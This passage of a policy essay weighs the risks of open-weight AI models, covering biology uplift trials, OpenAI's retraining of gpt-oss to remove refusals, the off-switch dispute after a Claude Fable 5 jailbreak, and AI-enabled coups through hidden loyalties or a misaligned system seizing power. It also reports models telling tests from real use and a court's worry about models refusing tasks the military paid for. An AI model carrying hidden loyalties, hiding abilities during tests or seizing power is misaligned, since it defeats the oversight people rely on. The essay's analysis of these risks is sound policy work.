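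Meta's version almost always refused, and the altered version almost always tried to help. After one to three hours, no participant had enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. All but one said the altered version was much more helpful. Altering the model cost about $200, while training one like it from scratch would have cost millions. Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, however well the developers had safeguarded the models. They proposed making developers liable for catastrophes that result from a release.

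A blogger who writes as 1a3orn soon answered in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). 1a3orn checked the biology citations in a policy paper on open-source models and found that a surprising number led back to one earlier experiment, apparently by the same team, that had no comparison group. The post argues that anyone who cites biological weapons against open models should show two things. The first, which 1a3orn calls the principle of substitution, is that a model gives people information they couldn't easily get from the internet or a textbook. An encyclopaedia, for example, already explains gunpowder. The second, the blocker principle, is that a lack of information is what stops people. Would-be makers of atomic bombs mainly lack refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If information were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon,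 a model could remove at most that 0.1%.

Gopal and colleagues' study had no group that used only a search engine, so nobody could tell whether Llama 2 helped more than searching would have. They anticipated this objection and answered that people use models for information they could find elsewhere because models make it simpler, and that how easy a task seems affects what people attempt. 1a3orn replied that the same argument would have been a case against Google's search engine when it was new.

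In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, one of Gopal's co-authors agreed that a search-only group would have made the study more rigorous, and that without one it didn't show that the open models of 2023 made bioterrorism much more likely. But the co-author still expected more capable open models to do so, because a good model acts as a cheap expert tutor, and asked the sceptics whether they would also bet that models would do nothing for drug research. A commenter who supports open source had already conceded that AI can help people make weapons, calling the claim that it's no use for this "ultimately a losing argument". But the commenter wanted evidence that AI helps more with weapons than with things in general, since electric lighting and paper help weapon-makers too.

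Other commenters disagreed about whether the debate concerned current or future models. One complained that open-source supporters always attack the idea that current models are dangerous, which the commenter said nobody serious believes. Another replied that safety advocates switch between current and future models when it suits them, and that nobody could tell which future models they would allow developers to publish. Both complaints were fair. 1a3orn had shown that the experiments proved little about models in 2023, which left the prediction about later models without evidence for or against it.

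### A trial in a laboratory

1a3orn also complained that the published experiments could never have found that open models were safe. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that could have found this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. A statistician randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their main outcome before the work began, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

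The companies' models were closed, but they ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests, so they were more like open-weight models than the public versions were.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks in the sequence. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The result surprised the people who had tried to predict it, including superforecasters, members of the public with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

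| Completion of the core tasks | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by Hong and colleagues when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on some lesser measures. On four of the five tasks, a larger share of the AI group succeeded, though none of those differences was statistically significant. The clearest gap was on a task that 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group completed. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap on that task widened to 79.7% versus 62.5% and was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21 of them.

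After seeing the data, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model to estimate how much AI would help with a typical task of this kind. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, and under this model the probability of some benefit is about 86%. An analysis chosen after a disappointing main result deserves less trust than the result registered in advance.

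### Two readings of one result

An open-weight advocate can take the trial as support for the blocker principle. Participants with unscreened access to the strongest models of the day were no better at finishing the core tasks than those with a search engine. Both groups were also given a laboratory, which a terrorist would have had to find and equip. Both named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and video may teach hand skills better than text does. The AI group rated the models less helpful in week eight than in week two, and those who used the models most were not measurably more successful on the one task where the researchers checked this.

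A safety advocate can answer that the trial gives a lower bound on how much AI can help. Its participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model an image of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and note that specialised biology models have since appeared. Success was also so rare in both groups that, by their calculation, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

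That figure shows roughly how far the main result should move someone. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the odds and that it makes no difference. A trial like this would find no significant benefit at least 95% of the time if AI made no difference, and 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds. The result is therefore about 1.5 times as likely if AI makes no difference, so the person's confidence that it makes no difference should rise from 50% to about 60%. The exact counts support that view somewhat more, because the AI group did slightly worse. Someone who expected a large effect could still reasonably expect one.

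Most of the uncertainty about later models is about how well users can apply what the models know. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested this with problems that people solve at a computer in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with scores from human experts who had internet access, novices with AI did better than the experts. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

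The gap between 4.16 at a computer and 1.42 in a laboratory fits both explanations. Physical skill may be a lasting obstacle that no model can remove, or novices may have been bad at getting help that the models could already give. In the second case, the gap may shrink as models become easier to use. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that he expects people to take their biology questions to AI agents, which will run specialised tools and explain the results in plain language. Most of these tools are already open source and have no guardrails.

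Zhang and colleagues also used mid-2025 models, although they published in 2026, and no one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of newer ones. The results are more up to date for open models than for closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. On those estimates, open models matched the ability of the models in the trial between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. The trial is therefore decent evidence about the open models that people can already download, if the general lag holds for biology too. It is much weaker evidence about the models that developers may publish in 2027, which Amodei's proposed tests would examine.

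### OpenAI's estimate for its own model

Marginal risk differs from uplift over a search engine, because an attacker who can't use a new open model may use an older or closed one. OpenAI tried to allow for this before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that testing the released version misses the danger, since attackers can retrain it. So they trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars might. This removed nearly all its refusals without making it less capable.

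Even after this treatment, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly all of the company's biology tests, and about as well as o3 on tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The retrained gpt-oss was usually the strongest of the open models tested, by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without much advancing what was already available, and OpenAI published the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same reasons for the decision, and adds that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

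The comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't retrain the rival open models in the same way. On the other hand, OpenAI was judging its own product, with tests that measure what a model knows rather than what a person can do with it. The laboratory trial showed that the two could differ greatly in mid-2025, and its results suggest that such tests exaggerated the danger. The AI group in that trial could use o3, among other models.

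People also draw opposite lessons from this estimate. Wallace and colleagues present it as part of the case for release. James Zhang, then a master's student at Tsinghua University, cites it as a reason for concern in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). He notes that an open model had come so close to a leading closed one and to human experts, and that OpenAI granted the release could add new capability. They agree about the scores, but OpenAI compares gpt-oss with what was already available, whereas Zhang looks at how close all of these models have come to expert ability.

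### Forecasts of an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if models had reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. That assumption is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues cite a test of this kind on which a leading model had already outscored 94% of expert virologists.

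The rise of 1.2 percentage points is the experts' estimate of what capable models do to the risk. It is not an estimate of what open weights do, since closed models have the same abilities and some attackers would get past their safeguards. The institute therefore also asked how various mitigations would change the forecast. The marginal risk of openness is the part of the rise that would disappear if developers kept comparable models closed. If that part is a share s of the total, then

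marginal risk of openness = s × 1.2 percentage points.

Someone who thinks closed models' safeguards stop most attackers will put s near 1, and someone who thinks attackers would evade them easily, or find an older open model good enough, will put it near 0. The two advocates in the pandemic example put the added risk at 1 point and 0.01 points. Dividing those estimates by the experts' 1.2 would give values of s of about 0.83 and 0.008, though the comparison is loose because the example was about a million deaths. Two people can therefore accept the same expert forecast and still differ a hundredfold on how much risk publishing weights adds.

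Some evidence bears on s. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models despite the safeguards. This favours the open-weight side because it suggests that closed models were not withholding much. But the participants were answering test questions and did not have to reveal a malicious purpose, and closed developers have become stricter. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that how quickly Anthropic's Claude Fable model refuses to answer shows how worried the company is about bioterrorism.

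The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after learning the laboratory trial's results. Their estimates fell into a notably narrower range once they had also seen each other's forecasts. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's results better than experts in biosecurity or virology had, which is a reason to be cautious about the median expert's 1.5% estimate.

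The institute also asked forecasters what a different result would have meant. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five. They evidently expect most of what a model adds in a laboratory not to carry over to an actual attack, presumably because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Doubling a baseline of 0.3% would bring the risk to 0.6%, well below the 1.5% in the earlier survey. The two questions differ, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but they show how much an estimate can depend on whether people imagine a model with expert knowledge or a novice who has succeeded in a laboratory.

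### Attackers, defenders and speed

Even if the two sides agreed that open models help attackers and defenders about equally, Amodei's view of biology implies that attackers would still gain more, because defence is slow. Gopal and colleagues made the same argument in 2023.

The argument depends on how much of each side's work a model can speed up. If a share a of a project is work that a model makes k times faster, then

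time with the model = (1 − a + a/k) × time without it.

Suppose for illustration that a model makes the tasks it can help with ten times faster, and that those tasks take up 50% of the time needed for an attack but 10% of the time needed to make and distribute a vaccine. The attacker then needs 55% of the original time and the defender 91%. Most of the vaccine programme consists of trials, manufacturing and delivery, which a model can't speed up much. If these shares were right, giving everyone the same model would widen the attacker's lead.

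1a3orn's blocker principle is about the same share. If an attack is also mostly physical work, a is small for the attacker too, and the model saves neither side much time. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since the AI group got further into the tasks but did not finish more of the core sequence. The trial tested only novices, though, and Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users may gain more because they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

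An open-weight advocate has two further replies. The first is that if physical materials are the bottleneck, a government can defend against an epidemic without relying on vaccines by controlling access to those materials, as it does with uranium. This works whether or not the model's weights are public. The second is that very few people want to cause an epidemic. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers already have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science* found it encouraging that, as far as anyone knows, people with such skills haven't used them to cause an epidemic, and doubted that clever models would change that.

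Safety advocates worry that a model would give those abilities to a different group of people. Transformer argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most, and gives the example of the average American mass shooter, who acts alone and has no special expertise. Trained researchers may be few and mostly well-disposed, but many more people have a grievance and no training. So the argument returns to how much models help novices. When the open-weight advocate asked whether AI is more useful for weapons than for other things, another commenter similarly replied that the relevant comparison was between offence and defence.

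Both the asymmetry argument and the reply leave out the size of the harm. An attacker with a pathogen that spreads needs to succeed only once, and that harm has to be weighed against many modest benefits, such as faster research. 1a3orn argues that because the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, a hundred such attacks could be acceptable if open models sped up cures for several cancers. Biosecurity researchers object that anthrax is the wrong comparison because they are worried about diseases that pass from person to person. A pandemic could kill millions, which would outweigh the benefits unless its probability were very small.

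### Cybersecurity

In hacking, defenders are less obviously slow, and Hugging Face's experience in July shows why they may want open models. But James Zhang reports growing doubt about whether wider access will favour defence. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to guard against all of them and can't yet trust AI tools enough to let them operate freely on the most sensitive systems. He cites an early poll of experts that suggests a growing consensus that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

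Safety advocates count on the lag between closed and open models to give defenders time to fix weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that lag at four to seven months for cyber capability. This is shorter than the six to twelve months that Casper and colleagues cite for models in general, though the figures measure different things and come from different dates.

The lag gives more protection when defenders repair weaknesses faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organisations repair half of their remaining weaknesses every two months. If a comparable open model arrived after four months, a quarter of the weaknesses would remain, and if it arrived after seven, about 9% would. If repairing half took six months instead, about 63% would remain after four months and about 45% after seven. The defenders who most need the time are also likely to be the least able to use it, such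 as small organisations with no security staff and no special access to a restricted model.

Estimates in this field also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues judged that the leading models were well below the skill of expert hackers and couldn't reliably carry out complex operations from start to finish. That was no longer true by the time Zhipu's open model was being compared with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's low estimate may have been right at the time, but it would have been outdated for a developer who relied on it a year later.

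### Small risks that add up

An estimate like OpenAI's can be correct for every release and still mislead about all of them together. Call the total risk after k releases R_k, and the risk before any of them R_0. The marginal risk of release k, measured against what was available just before, is R_k − R_(k−1). Adding up n releases gives

(R_1 − R_0) + (R_2 − R_1) + … + (R_n − R_(n−1)) = R_n − R_0.

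Small increases in risk from successive open models can add up to a large one. If ten successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by 10% over the one before, together they would multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, the top of the interval in the laboratory trial. A trial with 153 participants would be unlikely to detect any single step. The baseline can rise in this way because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and those companies can now compare their next models with gpt-oss.

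OpenAI could not have changed what other companies had published. If it had kept gpt-oss private, an attacker would have used a Chinese model of nearly equal ability, so the small difference was the right number for OpenAI's own decision. The sum, R_n − R_0, matters to someone who can choose a rule for every developer. An American law could not bind Chinese developers, which is one reason Amodei thinks testing would have to be global. It is therefore a mistake for a safety advocate to blame a single company for the whole sum, or for a government to set policy for a decade by looking at one release at a time.

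An open-weight advocate can make two more objections to adding up the risks of successive releases. The benefits add up too, so it would be unfair to compare the risk of ten models with the benefit of one. Defences also improve, so a model published in 2024 may pose less risk in 2028 than it did on the day of release. These are reasons to compare total risk with total benefit over the same period. They don't justify comparing each model only with the one before, because that can't show whether the total risk has become too large.

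### Which gaps can researchers measure?

Nobody can settle the dispute by waiting to see whether epidemics happen. The probability of ten years without a human-caused epidemic is about 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and about 86% if it is 1.5%. Such a decade would be only 1.13 times as likely under the lower estimate and would barely change anyone's mind, so researchers have to measure the steps that lead to an attack.

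The uplift that current models give novices can be measured, but it would take a large trial. Hong and colleagues had a 36% chance of detecting doubled odds with 153 participants. By a standard calculation, a 90% chance would take about 900 participants if the success rate were as low as in their trial. Fewer would be needed if the trial counted progress through the steps, as they did in their later analysis, but both sides would have to agree beforehand that this was a fair measure. The trial would also need repeating for each generation of models. Astral Codex Ten estimates that open models lag closed ones by six months, which may leave little time to run an eight-week trial on a closed model before open ones catch up.

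Researchers could also measure how much more an open model helps attackers than a closed one does, but no study so far has compared all the relevant conditions. A full comparison would give some people only a search engine, others a closed model with its safeguards on, and others an open model without refusals.

| Study | Search only | Model with safeguards | Model with safeguards reduced or removed |
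|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | no | yes | yes |
| Hong and colleagues | yes | no | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | yes | no |

The difference between the last two columns comes closest to the quantity the two camps dispute. Gopal and colleagues compared those conditions, but their study had 17 participants, who each saw both versions of the model, and the open model they used is now three years old.

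Researchers can also test whether a developer can make an open model that attackers can't turn to harm. OpenAI cut back the biological material in gpt-oss's training and found that the model's knowledge of biology was no weaker than expected. Casper and colleagues report that other teams had more success, with large reductions in what models know about dangerous biology, and they suspect that the details of the filtering matter. They also say that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training, so researchers would have to measure how much effort that takes. The cyber lag is easier still to observe, because evaluators can give the same hacking tests to open and closed models on the same day, and security firms can count how long organisations take to repair known weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance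 from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, finds growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. There is no comparable record of attacks in biology.

Bengio and colleagues warn that tests may miss a dangerous ability because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Some of the evidence in biology isn't public, because publishing it might help an attacker. In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, a SecureBio employee said that people in the field hold their views partly because of things they can't share. 1a3orn answered that an organisation that wants laws passed based on secret information has to be beyond reproach and should pay its critics to check its work. Such a check could narrow the gap between the two sides' estimates without making the information public.

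The number of people who would try is much harder to measure. A trial can show how many volunteers succeed, but not how many strangers would want to make a weapon if a model told them it was feasible. Forecasters disagree about this, and there is no good way to find out who is right. Nobody can measure uplift from models that don't exist yet. The best either side can do is write down what it expects the next trial to find, as the forecasters did before the last one, and see who was closer.

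## Do they disagree about how likely closed labs and governments are to abuse control?

The open-weight advocate in the exchange test favoured release partly because he thought keeping models closed would make tyranny more likely. That is also a belief about probability, but it concerns companies and governments rather than terrorists. Lambert (2026), a researcher on open models, lists who should control the technology among the opening questions of *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture for an AI safety course at Harvard.

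People who worry about control may have different events in mind. A company might use its own models to gain power over everyone else. A government might take over a company's models or switch them off. Or much of the economy might come to depend on a few suppliers, who could then change their prices and terms at will. Open weights would help against some of these dangers more than others.

### A company or a leader that uses AI to take power

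The fullest account of the first danger comes from people who worry about AI catastrophes. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a coup fails if enough soldiers refuse to follow orders or enough officials refuse to keep the state running. AI systems that could do their jobs would make their consent unnecessary, so a very small group, or even one person, might seize power in an established democracy.

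The paper describes three routes to a coup. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people rely on, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep exclusive access to models that are better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until a coup became feasible.

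Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against using AI to seize power, audit their models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. They fear concentrated power about as much as open-weight advocates do, but none of their proposals requires anyone to publish model weights.

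A commenter under the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting a coup with AI would also make it easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself, because whoever attempts the coup has to trust the AI to carry it out and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the commenter is right, a safety advocate who fears loss of control to AI has a second reason to fear coups.

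No survey like the Forecasting Research Institute's on epidemics appears to have asked forecasters how likely such a coup is. An estimate would have to multiply several probabilities:

P(coup) = P(AI can replace the people a coup needs) × P(a few people control it) × P(they try) × P(they succeed),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With invented values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.5, the result is 0.5%. Raising the chance that they try from 0.05 to 0.5 makes it 5%. Researchers can learn something about the first probability by testing models. The chance that they try depends on the character of a few people and on what they think they could get away with, and two informed people could easily differ tenfold about it.

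### The order against Claude Fable 5

A government can control a closed model it didn't build by giving orders to the company that runs it. The US government did this to Anthropic in June 2026.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter citing national security. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter told the company to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the stronger model underlying it, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its less powerful models running. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports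 that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5's users from accessing Mythos's hacking abilities. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

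The likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for certain activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such notices to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but an order covering all foreigners had no precedent.

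The order had supporters. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, relays an Axios report that Amazon had warned the White House after its researchers jailbroke the model. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the administration. But about 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter saying that the order had taken the best models away from cyber defenders. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day, after a shutdown of nearly three weeks.

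People who favour open weights saw the affair as showing the danger of a single point of control. The software developer Reece (2026) wrote that it might be an argument for open weights and less centralised control. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called it a wake-up call for organisations to run models on their own machines, at least for critical work. The Chinese developer Zhipu launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the order as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Zhipu's shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Hugging Face used the same model in July to analyse the attack on its systems.

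Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, not to the power itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Next Web sees a tension between this position and the company's refusal to sign the July letter. In June Anthropic had argued that restricting one model did not remove its abilities from the world, and open-weight advocates make a similar argument about a ban on Chinese models. But The Next Web also points out that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, which is different from giving away a copy that nobody controls. Some safety advocates regard the episode as a useful precedent. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, welcomes a proposed requirement that developers be able to shut their models down, and lists the June export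 controls as one way to enforce it.

Had Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, the order couldn't have ended anyone's access, and nobody could have withdrawn the model if the jailbreak had been dangerous. Both sides therefore have the same off switch in mind. Its yearly value, compared with having no switch, is roughly

g × G − b × B,

where g is the yearly probability that someone uses it to prevent a catastrophe, G is the harm prevented, b is the expected number of wrongful uses a year and B is the harm that each one does.

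Suppose a government wrongly shuts down a leading model for three weeks every year, so b is 1, and the switch prevents a pandemic once in 1,000 years. The switch is worth having if the pandemic would be more than 1,000 times as bad as a shutdown, and most people would say a million deaths are much worse than that. So shutdowns like June's are a weak reason for giving up the switch. Opponents of the switch could make a stronger case by arguing that g is tiny, because an attacker refused by one model will use another. They could also argue that B might be far greater than the cost of an outage, because a government could use its control over AI to keep itself in power.

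Nobody seems to have published a probability for another order of this kind, and the record is too short to give a precise one. As far as anyone knows, the government issued one such order in the three and a half years between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. If such orders come at random and at a steady rate, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about one every 140 years to three every two years. The rate is probably rising, since models are now powerful enough for officials to care about them, but one event is too few to estimate how fast.

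### The Defense Department's quarrel with Anthropic

The other dispute was about who decides what the military may do with a model. Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, but its contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei (2026) explains these exclusions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He thinks current AI is too unreliable for such weapons, and that mass surveillance is incompatible with democracy even where it is legal. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

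The Department wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Department argued that a private vendor shouldn't dictate how the military uses a tool it has bought. It also argued that laws and military policies already covered Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Department's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

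Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a court opinion. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei until 27 February to agree, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. Amodei said that day that officials had threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered its removal within 180 days.

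Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Federal court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk under the law | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| What the court thought caused the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
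| Outcome | designation unlawful | designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin wrote that invoking national security is no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted the Department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. In Washington, the majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that under the law the company's conduct mattered, not its motives. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military thought it had paid for. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes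 their worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and on 18 November the administration urged it to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

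An open-weight advocate can find support in either ruling. If Lin is right, the government punished a company for its views and could do the same to any supplier the public depends on. If the appeals court is right, a company can build its own limits into a tool that an army relies on, and the army may find out only when the tool stops. Such limits resemble the hidden loyalties in the coups paper, although Anthropic had stated its two limits openly. The appeals court thought that training could constrain the military even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A customer who runs a model on its own machines is therefore still exposed to its maker's choices unless it can also retrain the model.

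A safety advocate can reply that Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance. If Claude had been an open-weight model, refusing would not have stopped the Department, which could have downloaded the model and retrained it for any purpose. Open weights let governments do without suppliers, just as they do for start-ups. But two other companies agreed to the Department's terms, which weakens this reply. One company's refusal restrains a government only if the others also refuse or its model is much better than theirs. The episode also gives the next company a reason to agree. In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

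### Dependence on a few suppliers

When a market has few sellers, buyers can become dependent on them even if the sellers have no bad intentions. Three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that American businesses send through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which has an interest in open models. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta publishes some of its models, argued in an August essay that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself a danger.

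Forecasting matters less here because dependence on closed labs already exists. People disagree about how bad it is. It may mean higher bills for a large company, but others may find no suitable model to rent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them.

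Open weights help most with this danger. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that the companies hosting a published model compete with one another, which pushes its price down towards the cost of computing. Yet NDTV reports that large companies' use of open models has fallen because they will pay extra for managed services and the best performance. An open-weight advocate can answer that the option to leave restrains a supplier even if few customers use it, as long as the supplier believes they might.

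### Do published weights disperse power?

The remedy is less certain for the other dangers, because the power a model gives someone also depends on how many copies they can run. Suppose a company can run 100,000 copies of its best model and a newspaper can afford 100. If the company publishes the model, the newspaper's copies become as good as the company's, but the company still has 1,000 times as many. Training also takes scarce computing power, so the newspaper must wait for the company or a rival developer to publish each improvement. Publishing weights also doesn't remove the power of whoever controls the chips, and NDTV points out that most of the chips that run open models come from Nvidia.

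Companies also decide what to publish. The coups paper's third route depends on a few people keeping the strongest models to themselves, and publishing weaker ones wouldn't stop them. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model can therefore complete tasks about

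2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as the best open one can. That seems a modest lead. But if AI research sped up until the length doubled every month, the same lag of 4.4 months would mean tasks about 21 times as long. Mozilla's figures suggest that open models are currently improving faster than closed ones, which would shrink the lag. They also cover only models that people outside the companies can test, so the lead of a company's internal models may be longer.

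Both points have good replies. The newspaper isn't alone, and 1,000 organisations with 100 copies each could together match the company. They also don't need as many copies as the company to defend themselves. To find weaknesses in its own computers, an opposition party needs only a capable enough model and enough copies to check one network. Dispersal may therefore help more against a hacking campaign than against an army of robots.

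The strongest reply is that nobody can switch off weights that people have already downloaded. Melious, a company that hosts open models in Europe, says in *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch* that a foreign government can't centrally switch off models already running there. It admits that export rules can still stop weights at the source, and that it can't offer the most capable models. Downloaded models also become outdated, so someone who lost access to new models in June 2026 would still have a working assistant in 2028, but would be competing with people who had much better ones. A government could also order the large hosting companies in its own country to stop running a model, leaving it only to people with enough hardware to run it themselves. So open weights protect people well against a sudden loss of service, but much less well against being left behind.

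Publishing a model's weights can also help someone who wants to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want models that refuse to take part in a coup, but anyone who has the weights can train those refusals away. A general who needs obedient systems could adapt an open model without any AI company's help or knowledge. But publication also lets outsiders search a model for hidden loyalties, although they may not find them. Of the coups paper's routes to power, publication would therefore make the first (obedient AI systems) easier, the second (hidden loyalties) probably harder, and the third (exclusive access to powerful AI) harder only if companies published their best models.

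### Forecasts about institutions, and unequal scrutiny

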